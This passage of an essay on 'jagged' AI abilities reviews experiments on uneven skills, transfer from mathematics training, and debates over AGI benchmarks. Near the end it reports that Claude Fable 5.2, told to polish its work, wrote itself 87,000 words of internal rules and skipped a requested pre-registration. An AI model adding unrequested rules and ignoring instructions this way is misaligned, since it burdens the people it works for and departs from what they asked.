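Neither finding reveals a mechanism. Newer phones tend to have better cameras, batteries and screens than older ones because manufacturers improved them all at once. A factor analysis of phones would therefore find a strong factor of general quality, even though a battery and a camera work in quite different ways. Jaggedness also doesn't prove that a system's abilities have separate causes. A runner's heart and lungs help her both on land and in water, but she may still be a poor swimmer.

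### How many dimensions intelligence has

In November 2026 the economist Robin Hanson asked whether making AIs extraordinarily good at a few things, such as mathematics and coding, would let them learn most other jobs far more easily, or whether developers would have to put a great deal of work into each area separately. He described this as a question about how many dimensions intelligence has.

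Hanson compared AI with a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. People who learn mathematics well tend to be good at learning other hard things, so choosing the best mathematics students for a country's most important jobs might go quite well. This requires only that the abilities be correlated across people, not that learning mathematics improves a person's other skills. But a country that taught little except mathematics, and hoped to live by selling mathematical advice, would not get rich, because demand for the advice is small and practice at mathematics does little for skill in other professions.

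Hanson bets that cleverer people mostly have better brain hardware rather than a few general tricks for learning. If so, there may be none for an AI to discover through mathematics. Even if AIs soon became vastly better at mathematics and coding, he expects they would take decades to spread through the rest of the economy. As evidence, he says that AI has made little difference to most other jobs, and that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI made them much more productive.

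The evidence about jobs is rather weak. Companies often decide on pay and hiring once a year, and a programmer's colleagues still have to review AI-written code before using it. These delays would slow the effects of AI even if it could learn any job in an afternoon. Hanson's analogy is more persuasive, but it is about people, who start with similar brains and can practice only a few things in a lifetime.

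Epoch AI calls the opposite possibility the "deep" world, in which one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. The best evidence for it is that models trained to predict ordinary text overtook many programs built for particular language tasks. Astra's success at games whose rules it hadn't been given also fits. Ruan and colleagues' successful predictions fit too, although a common cause such as the amount of training could also explain them.

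The strongest reply to Hanson is that building AI consists largely of mathematics and coding, so an AI that excelled at both could design better ways for machines to learn everything else, even if its own skills did not transfer directly to other jobs. Hanson would presumably answer that even with better methods, an AI learning to nurse would need patients to practice on, and that for many jobs nobody has recorded the experience an AI would need. This objection matters less if the new methods require little practice, but nobody knows how much they would require.

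Epoch AI's analysis slightly favours Hanson's view. It contrasts the deep world with a "contingent" one, in which developers have to work on each ability separately and models improve at many things because customers want them to. Claudiness is mild evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and other tasks that involve many actions, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. A year later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have started to invest in mathematics, or a general improvement may have made Claude better at mathematics too.

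The contingent view also does not imply slow progress. Epoch thinks developers could keep improving scores on every benchmark, as long as they have enough training data, computing and money. Each gain would need its own resources, because progress on one benchmark would do little to raise scores on the others. Someone could therefore agree with Hanson that intelligence has many dimensions and still expect AI to advance along most of them within a few years.

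Epoch suggests testing the two views with a benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether it correlates with general capability. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. A more informative test would be to train one of two copies of a model further on mathematics and code alone, then teach both copies an unrelated job, such as scheduling a hospital's nurses. If the copy with the extra training needed far fewer examples to learn the job, Hanson would probably be wrong.

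## Why training produces uneven ability

The two most common explanations for uneven ability are that training data covers some subjects in millions of pages and others hardly at all, and that companies can automatically check some kinds of work, such as proofs, but not others, such as wedding plans. Researchers also blame shortcuts, which are rules that work on common inputs but fail on rare ones, and limits such as the lack of a lasting memory.

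Outsiders cannot easily test any of these explanations on a commercial model because they do not know what it was trained on. Some of the clearest evidence therefore comes from much smaller models.

### Gaps in the training data

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) taught a small language model to solve the 15 puzzle. The player slides 15 numbered tiles around a 4×4 grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order.

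He wrote each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a period. The first 16 symbols give the starting board, each later symbol names the tile that moves next, and the period means the puzzle is solved. A conventional program, the "teacher", solved a million random boards. The model started with no knowledge and learned to predict the next symbol of the teacher's solutions, much as larger models learn to predict the next word.

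It then solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests it made exactly the moves the teacher would have made. It could not have memorized the answers, because there are about 10.5 trillion possible boards.

But the model failed on a board that needed only one move. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a period. In both cases it gave its first mistake a probability of more than 97%.

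Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set most likely had no starting board that easy. The model had still practiced the last move constantly, since every solution passes through a board one move from the end. It made that move correctly at the end of nearly every test, but couldn't make it when a test began one move from the solution. If it had learned to work out the current position and choose a move from that alone, the starting board would not have mattered.

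People usually learn easy Go positions before hard ones. KataGo, an expert-level Go program, can lose to ring-shaped groups of stones in positions a beginner could handle, because such positions were rare in its training.

A good average can hide gaps like these. The economist Joshua Gans explains how in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, which treats tasks as points on a line. The AI has the correct answer at some scattered points and estimates every other answer from the nearest known point on each side. Its estimates are least reliable in the middle of a long gap.

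Gans compares this to a bridge on pylons whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. An engineer would report an average span of 5 meters. But someone who walks across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If her limit is an average of 6 meters, she would cross based on the engineer's figure, even though the average she experiences is over her limit.

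The model also gives a formula for the error. At a distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

d(X − d) / X,

which averages X/6 over the whole gap. The short gaps therefore have an average error of 0.33 and the long ones 1.33. Averaging the two gaps gives 0.83, but a user whose questions are spread evenly along the line experiences 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.8 × 1.33 = 1.13. If the known points are scattered at random, the user's average error is exactly twice what the average gap suggests.

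A user who could see the gaps would rely on the AI only near the known points, and would benefit even from an AI too unreliable to use blindly. This result describes an imaginary AI and assumes that questions are spread evenly. But people write and ask more about popular subjects, so they may encounter the gaps less often than the model implies.

### Rewards and the allocation of training

Training could favor some abilities over others even if the data covered them all equally. In mathematics and code, a program can check a model's answers and reward the correct ones, so a company can give the model far more practice in these areas than at tasks that only people can judge.

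*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) presents a mathematical theory of how training produces uneven ability. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each of which reduces the training error and may improve several abilities by different amounts. Shu and Wei calculate each ability's share of this improvement, which they call optimization energy, and measure jaggedness by how widely the abilities' total gains vary.

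The simplest example has two abilities, one of which affects the error much more than the other. Suppose each training step removes 50% of the remaining error in arithmetic, but only 0.5% of the remaining error in planning. After ten steps, the model has made 99.9% of the possible progress in arithmetic and 4.9% in planning. The model can learn to plan, but training improves its planning slowly.

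The main theorem is that if training concentrates on a few abilities, the gains must be uneven by at least a certain amount. The proof has a gap, because it derives a minimum difference between the gains from a minimum size for each gain. If one unit of training can raise an ability by anything from 1 to 2 points, an ability that gets one unit and another that gets two could both gain 2 points, so uneven training could produce even gains. The theorem holds if every unit has the same effect. It also holds in the extreme case where some abilities get almost no training, since they will gain almost nothing.

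Another theorem is that, with a fixed amount of training, favoring one ability leaves less for the others unless the abilities overlap. For example, if two abilities respond equally strongly to training and the directions in which they improve have a cosine of 0.5, a step that raises one by a point also raises the other by about half a point. If the cosine is negative, the step makes the other ability worse.

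These are proofs and attempted proofs about a simplified model of training. Shu and Wei also make five predictions about real systems, none of which they have tested. One is that early concentration of training will predict later unevenness better than model size does. Another is that adding objectives for neglected abilities will revive them.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rewards directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with its answers checked automatically. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, with its answers scored by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They also tested General-Reasoner, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions, all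 with checkable answers and drawn from many subjects.

| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0 | 85.4 | 65.0 |
| Chat with reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

The results support the explanation for conversation, where practice on even a huge number of checkable questions left the score near 65. But chat practice improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did, even though the reward model had no correct answers for comparison. An ability that can't be checked automatically therefore need not stay weak if a company can train a decent judge. However, another language model scored the conversations, and its scores may just reflect preferences it shared with the reward model.

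### Shortcuts that usually work

A model can train on plenty of examples of a task and still learn the wrong rule if a simpler rule nearly always gives the right answer. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* describes a software engineer, Anuradha Weeraman, who told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. "Walk if it's close" is good advice for almost every errand, but he needed to have the car with him for this one. If a shortcut gives the right answer in 999 of every 1,000 training examples, only the remaining example pushes the model toward the proper rule.

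A team led by Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa used street directions to test whether transformers form a coherent picture of the world or rely on shortcuts, according to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*. Brodsky's *How smart is machine intelligence?* reports that models gave good directions through New York but failed badly once the researchers added simple detours. A person can plan a way around a closed street with an accurate mental map, but not by knowing only which turn usually comes next.

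Familiar examples can also mislead a model about something new. ARC Prize studied why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so badly at the games in ARC-AGI-3 and found that both kept mistaking them for games from their training data, such as *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*. GPT-5.5 labeled a game about key combinations as possibly *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks. The Decoder points out that a person who knew *Breakout* would almost never make this mistake.

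ARC Prize also found that the models identified individual effects but did not combine them. In one game, Opus 4.7 inferred within six steps that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-6 Astra mastered these games a few months later, so neither failure was a permanent limit of language models.

### Input format, memory and learning after release

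Some weaknesses come from how a model receives information. Language models process text as tokens, so a long word may reach the model as two or three numbers that do not represent its individual letters. The model has to learn the spelling from other text, while a child can see the letters in the word.

Memory is another limit. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of four models, including GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 8-puzzle, which is similar to Bhatia's puzzle but smaller. The models could not run code or use other tools, so they had to keep track of the board themselves. They often lost track of it and made illegal moves. A few lines of code could have stored the board perfectly, so this weakness matters much less in products that let the model write and run programs.

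People also fill gaps in their ability by practicing at work. But companies normally stop changing a model's parameters before they release it, so the model will probably repeat its mistakes unless other software stores notes about them.

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* lists simple tasks, including a sliding puzzle, that models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini had trouble with. Its author is certain that training on these tasks would fix the failures, but doubts that such systems can handle truly new problems, because all their other training had not already fixed them. Astra's success at unfamiliar games has since weakened this argument, but not for tasks that take weeks of experience to learn.

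A company could keep training a model after release, but new training may damage old skills. One experiment measured this damage exactly, along with several other possible causes of uneven ability.

### The two-layer experiment

In October 2026, Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, investigated what a neural network learns about an intermediate step when its training rewards only the final answer. He designed a task with two layers:

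1. **The lower layer is addition.** A board consists of four records, each of which puts a weight of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 9 into one of five slots. The lower layer is the total weight in each slot.
2. **The upper layer is prediction.** Only the total in slot 1 matters. A total of 12 or less makes the board low, 13 to 23 makes it neutral, and 24 or more makes it high. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. If the switch is off, the next board is low with probability 1/2 and neutral or high with probability 1/4 each. If it is on, high has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

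Suppose slot 1 contains a 9 and a 4. Its total is 13, so the board is neutral. If the previous board was low, the switch is off and the next board will most likely be low. If the previous board was high, the next will most likely be high. A network therefore has to classify the current board and remember earlier ones.

Tsiokos trained small recurrent networks, which carry information from one board to the next, on the prediction alone. He trained three copies of each network from different random starting values. He then checked what the networks had learned about the totals using probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a quantity from a network's internal numbers.

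After training, a probe could read the slot 1 total correctly on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before. For the other four slots, its accuracy fell from about 30% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe's accuracy fell only from about 60% to 38%, so the information had become harder to read but had not necessarily disappeared. In a version of the task that required all five totals, a probe could read all five 88–95% of the time.

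The networks neglected four totals, which is not very surprising and cannot explain their bad predictions, because the correct prediction does not depend on those totals. The errors in reading slot 1 are more informative.

The networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of Tsiokos's limit for success. But on sequences he constructed to test their memory of the switch, their worst predictions were off by about 25 percentage points, the error a network would make if it had the switch in the wrong position.

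He also checked all 24,435 possible sets of totals with networks from a later round of training. The three copies misclassified 58, 328 and 87 boards. Of these, 57, 289 and 87 had a slot 1 total of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, next to a cutoff, though only 3.8% of all boards have such totals. Extra training on boards at the cutoffs did not reliably fix the errors, so a shortage of examples was not the only cause.

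Tsiokos then changed one thing at a time. Some networks had learned to calculate the totals as a separate output, which they did mostly correctly, but the part that made the prediction did not receive it. Connecting the two reduced the errors. He also gave networks the exact totals in two different forms:

| Condition | Boards in the wrong category (three copies) |
|---|---|
| Learned totals, not connected to the prediction | 331, 725, 637 |
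| Learned totals, connected | 117, 43, 39 |
| Exact totals, each as a number on a scale | 317, 121, 10 |
| Exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value | 0, 0, 2 |

The last two rows are good evidence that the form of an input matters, since both contain the same information. This is probably because a network has to find the boundary between 12 and 13 when they are neighboring points on a scale, but not when each has its own input. Tsiokos did not test this explanation.

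To study the damage from further training, he trained three copies of a network that calculated the totals perfectly on the prediction alone. After a single training step, the copies were right on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 short sequences. With steps a tenth of the normal size, they were right on 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553. When he stopped the prediction errors from changing the network that calculated the totals, it lost no accuracy.

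Tsiokos does not claim that large language models work this way, and calls that "a test to run". His networks had about 40,000 parameters, and he studied one family of tasks with three copies per condition. Being able to read a total with a probe does not prove that the network uses it. His constructed sequences do not show how often the errors would occur in normal use, and he did not establish why training on the prediction destroys the addition. He examined 42 sequences with large errors in detail and left 19 unexplained. Some networks with exact totals still failed his full set of tests.

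### Whether more scale smooths the profile

Doubling the number of pylons on Gans's bridge would shorten its spans to 1 and 4 meters and reduce the walker's average span from 6.8 to 3.4 meters, but she would still spend 80% of her walk on the longer spans. Gans concludes that scaling makes a model better everywhere without making it more even.

The same number of new pylons would do more good if the builder put them all under the long spans. Each 8-meter span would become three spans of about 2.7 meters. The walker's average would be 2.5 meters, and the bridge would be almost perfectly even.

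Bhatia's puzzle has a similar remedy. Deliberately adding a thousand easy boards to the training set would probably help far more than enlarging it with random ones. A random training set would have to be about ten million times as large to include the solved board once, on average.

An uneven model may still be good enough. The walker who accepts an average of 6 meters can safely use the bridge with twice as many pylons, where no span is longer than 4 meters. More training can also close a gap completely if the neglected ability has some effect on the training error. In the example with arithmetic and planning, the model has made 99.3% of the possible progress in planning after 1,000 steps. If planning had no effect on the error, it would improve only through its overlap with other abilities.

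Yin and colleagues found that broader training can make a model's abilities more even with little loss. When they replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat and used the same reward model for both, the MATH500 score fell only from 78.8 to 78.6, while the conversation score rose from 65.8 to 76.6. But a company has to find a gap before it can fill it, and Bhatia's model looked nearly perfect until he tried a board that a six-year-old could solve.

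### Whether mathematics and code improve other abilities

Companies would not need to find every gap if training on mathematics and code improved everything else. Robin Hanson doubts that it does.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that had been given extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other areas. The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. One learned to imitate another model's worked solutions. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and got a reward for correct answers.

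| Average score on | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper's four scores average 51.0, not the 60.0 it prints. Reinforcement learning transferred well, while imitation hurt performance on tasks that need little reasoning. But the gains were very uneven. About two-thirds of the improvement in other reasoning came from a single planning test, on which the original model had scored only 10.7. The score on a test of medical questions rose by just 2.6 points. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics does less damage than imitation, but that the gains outside mathematics are limited.

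Transfer also depends on the original model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Suppose a model tries algebra on 50% of problems, systematic search on 30% and estimation on 20%. Suppose also that the training problems reward algebra and search equally but never reward estimation. In the idealized version of this theory, training removes estimation and leaves the other two in their old proportions, so the model now uses algebra 62.5% of the time and search 37.5%. If it treats a new task as similar to the training problems, it will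 do better where search works, because it searches more often, but it will fail completely where only estimation works.

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not used on that question. Some of these strategies may have been new, and others may have been too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

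Mathematics seems to be unusually good practice for other tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares the guaranteed minimum scores, rather than the averages, of models trained on mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning. Training on mathematics raised scores in all three other areas, by as much as 25.9 points in general reasoning, while training on database queries lowered mathematics scores by 4.0 points. A survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), cites an experiment in which training on code alone also made a model slightly worse at mathematics.

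What a model learns from practice may matter more than the subject it practices on. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes experiments with artificial equations about strings of text, in which changing the model's reasoning strategies made it much better at unfamiliar problems.

These results count against the strongest version of Hanson's view, that developers must work on every area separately. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, mathematics practice raised the coding score by 24 points, though the prompts contained almost no programming. But some of the gains probably came from basic habits, such as answering the question clearly, that Qwen's base models had not yet learned. This would explain how 5,000 mathematics problems more than doubled a conversation score. A leading commercial model already has those habits, so more mathematics might help it much less.

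The experiments also used written tests and fairly small models, and measured scores right after training. None taught a model a new job, which is what Hanson's question was about.

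## Whether the failed predictions discredit the tests or the judges

People have often said that a machine would need general intelligence to do a certain task, watched a machine do it, and then denied that the machine had general intelligence. If they are right to deny it, the task was a bad test; otherwise, they are judging machines unfairly.

### Three explanations of the pattern

The blogger Scott Alexander described this pattern in his 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. His examples include chess, the Winograd schemas, poetry and new mathematical proofs. He also recalls that when he studied philosophy around 2004, many philosophers thought a computer was probably conscious if it said so without being programmed to. Language models later said they were conscious, and people assumed they were imitating human writing.

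Alexander suggests three possible lessons:

1. It is surprisingly easy to imitate intelligence without having any.
2. People's egos are too fragile to let them call any machine intelligent.
3. Intelligence consists of parts that don't look intelligent, such as search, statistics and pattern matching, so an ability stops looking intelligent once people know how it works.

He agrees with all three but suspects that the last is the most important.

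Imitation is a good explanation of ELIZA, the 1960s chat program, but not of chess programs, because a program that imitates winning moves well enough wins the game. Deep Blue really could play chess, and people had been wrong about what playing chess takes.

It is harder to rule out that fragile egos bias the judges, though hiding who did the work removes the problem. The Oregon audience that took EMI's piece for Bach did not know a program had written it. If they had thought less of the piece after finding out, they might have been prejudiced, or they might have been reasonably responding to the news that the program worked by recombining fragments of Bach.

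Alexander's last explanation is probably right about why machines disappoint people, but it doesn't follow that intelligence may be a "meaningless concept", as he goes on to suggest. None of a cat's molecules is alive, yet it makes sense to say that a cat is alive and a stone isn't. Brain cells aren't intelligent either, so "it is only search" is a poor reason to deny that a machine is intelligent.

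### Abilities that turned out not to be enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, defends some changes of mind about what AGI requires in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. He had thought that general understanding, reasoning and learning from a few examples would be enough for AGI, and by the end of 2025 AI had made great progress in all three. But AI companies still earned a tiny fraction of the tens of trillions of dollars a year that knowledge workers earn. Patel concludes that there is more to intelligence, and to work, than he had realized.

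Patel thinks the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that AI would struggle to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel sided with the biologist because her job includes many such judgments, which vary between laboratories, and it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a separate training program for each. A new human assistant can learn them from a few explanations.

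Patel has a good reason for changing his mind, because he learned that a machine's success had less effect than he expected. But revenue is an imperfect measure of ability. Competition can keep the price of a very useful product low, and companies may take years to reorganize their work around it. Patel rejects the explanation that companies are slow, arguing that they can hire skilled immigrants who become useful almost immediately, and that a humanlike AI would settle in even faster. His argument is reasonable for an AI that can do a whole job, but less convincing for one that can do 60% of a job very well, because somebody still has to rearrange the other 40%.

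He also expects to say in 2030 that AI has made a lot of progress but still lacks something. His standard can still be met, because he now suggests defining AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and other people can hold him to that figure. He expects to revise his list of the abilities needed to get there, not the figure itself.

### What passing a test proves

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that nobody can infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. It is a fallacy, called affirming the consequent, to conclude that a system is generally intelligent because it passed a test that a generally intelligent system would pass. In the same way, Roitblat points out, nobody can tell who took the cookies just from the fact that they are missing.

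His example is the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule for changing colored grids. People could go through every possible grid pattern in advance and label the sensible ones with their rules, so that the program only had to report what people had decided. Roitblat calls this plausible, but it would be hopeless in practice. A three-by-three grid can be filled with ten colors in a billion ways. At one pattern per second, someone would need about 32 years without a break to look through them all, and ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30.

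His example of a real system is more persuasive. A Bongard problem shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver must say what the drawings in one group share that the others lack. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do fairly well at a simplified version. The network received five drawings from each group and only had to choose which of two further drawings belonged with the first group. He had already trained it on a million images built from 24 basic shapes. Anyone who saw only its score could easily have thought it solved the original, open-ended problems.

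Roitblat therefore thinks that people who seem to move the goalposts are tacitly recognizing that a system can solve a problem without general intelligence. He is right that passing a test doesn't prove general intelligence, but it can still be evidence of it. Missing cookies don't prove that a child took them, but they make it more likely, especially if no one else could have opened the jar.

How much a pass should change someone's mind depends on how often systems without general intelligence pass too. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 systems are generally intelligent, and that 90% of those pass a test:

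| | If 1% of the other systems pass | If 30% of the other systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| Generally intelligent systems that pass | 450 | 450 |
| Other systems that pass | 95 | 2,850 |
| Chance that a system that passes is generally intelligent | 83% | 14% |

Hofstadter might have accepted something like the 1% column for chess in 1979. Deep Blue and its successors then showed that programs with no other abilities can become champions, so he had to move to the 30% column, or further. His estimate of the chance that the next champion has general intelligence would fall from 83% to 14% or less, even if his idea of general intelligence stayed the same. He would only have corrected a mistake about chess, though an onlooker might accuse him of moving the goalposts.

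But if he moved to the 30% column whenever a machine passed, whatever else it could do, no test could ever convince him.

### The 2026 dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argued that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's summary for UC San Diego, they say that general intelligence requires breadth and reasonable depth, but not perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking. No person is perfect or knows everything. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

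They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest includes ordinary conversation, the next includes Olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think that leading models have reached the first two, and that few people ever reach the third. They also answer several objections by comparing models with people. They compare models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories, and they answer the objection that models have no bodies by arguing that the physicist Stephen Hawking's severe disability did not make him less intelligent.

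Philosophers discussed the comment in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes Chen and his colleagues as saying that no single test is definitive, "but evidence accumulates". How fast it accumulates depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose again that general intelligence has a prior probability of 5%, and that 30% of systems without it pass each test. One pass raises the probability to 14%, two to 32%, three to 59% and four to 81%. But this assumes that passing one test does not make a system of either kind more likely to pass the next. If every system that passes one test passes all four, the probability stays at 14%.

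Language models are somewhere in between. They learned to translate, chat and take exams from much the same text, so one success makes the others less surprising. Still, a model can be good at one task without being good at another. GPT-4o knew far more than ELIZA but was no better at passing for human.

In one reply, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their short response in *Nature*. They say that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on well-known tests don't show this. Companies often train models on questions very similar to those in the tests.

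They also argue that different processes can produce similar behavior. In a 1960s experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the photographs before. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about other things. In a more recent experiment, language models and people judged the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or refuse to judge, while the models usually gave a confident answer.

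The news experiment is a strong argument against treating matching answers as matching abilities. But Quattrociocchi and his colleagues go too far in concluding that similar behavior alone gives no insight into the underlying process. They found the difference by observing behavior, specifically how people and models responded to uncertainty, so a more careful behavioral test can reveal differences that a simpler one misses.

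They also attribute AI's success with some of Erdős's problems to rapid searching and recombining of existing techniques. This is less convincing, because mathematicians solve many problems that way too. Their complaint that models depend on people to set their tasks and check the results is stronger.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objected that Chen and his colleagues treated people and models as equally mysterious. Scientists don't fully understand how brains produce intelligent behavior, but they know that language models work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what models do, and that establishing that a machine has general intelligence would require showing that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behavior.

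No machine could meet that standard, because every machine's behavior comes from its mechanism. People would fail it too if neuroscientists ever finished explaining the brain. Vannacci is right that knowing how a system was built should affect how we interpret its success, but that knowledge alone can't settle the matter.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the point in a comment on Daily Nous. A shopper in a grocery store can recognize real fruit at a glance. If she knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes, she would be right to look more closely, even though the fruit looked the same as before. That knowledge moves her from the 1% column of the table to the 30% column. Engineers have spent decades building machines to give humanlike answers, so asking for more evidence from a machine than from a person is not necessarily a bias.

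Maudlin also said that no output alone could convince him. He imagined a table that lists a good reply to everything anyone could type. It would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. This shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But Maudlin acknowledged that such a table would be too large to exist, so no actual machine uses one, and a real machine's answers can still be good evidence of intelligence.

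In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, reject the idea that people are generally intelligent. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, is not good at chess, because an ordinary computer can easily beat him. In their view, people are good at a limited range of tasks that evolution made important, and cannot see how many tasks lie outside that range.

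Under this definition, people don't have general intelligence, so any claim that a task people can do requires it is false. That makes the old predictions less interesting, but it doesn't make them more foolish, because the people who made them were plainly thinking of the range of abilities that humans have.

### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick tried to judge a single model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks from several unrelated fields. He had early access to the model and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as an AI that can match most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he admits, most actual jobs.

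- **Hardware.** He asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a knob and a few colored keys into a game console. Mollick knew of no published instructions. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six games, all on the first try.
- **Business.** He asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, based on the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship and would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before launching it, so nobody knows whether it would have made money. Fable put the chance of success at 20–40%.
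- **Literature.** He asked for a website that recreated a notoriously hard course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable could fix each problem in minutes once he complained, but it had not noticed any of them.
- **Research.** Fable wrote an economics paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. When Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from a second-year PhD student. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked it to register its methods publicly in advance, which it did not do.

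Another test showed the same trouble with knowing when to stop. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) reports that Fable, in charge of a group of other AI agents, built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. Many were poor, so Mollick told it to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones. Within days it had set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

Mollick called Fable "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He thought its weaknesses had shifted from simple mistakes to lapses of taste and judgment, which are harder to describe. The label "Jagged AGI" is a poor guide to how good a model is, since he had already used it in April 2025 for o3 and Gemini 2.5, which were much weaker.

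These tests are good evidence of breadth, because one system did well at tasks with little in common. They are weaker evidence that the system matches most experts, because one person chose the tasks and judged most of the results, without comparing them with experts' work on the same assignments. Nobody had fully checked the paper. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing and recommended it to sceptics, but could not afford to repeat it. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* adds that for most everyday purposes the model is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, which fits Patel's complaint that models become impressive faster than they become useful.

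Mollick and Patel could both be right about Fable. It may be close to matching experts at most individual computer tasks and still be far from doing 95% of knowledge-work jobs, because a job also requires someone to notice that the website is dull or the paper is too long.

### Controls that can reveal a method

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the usual tests are badly designed for machines. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she points out that exams for people are designed on the assumption that the candidate has not memorized thousands of books or much of the internet. A law student who passes the bar exam can probably handle similar legal problems, but we can't assume the same of a language model. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) similarly expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar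 patterns.

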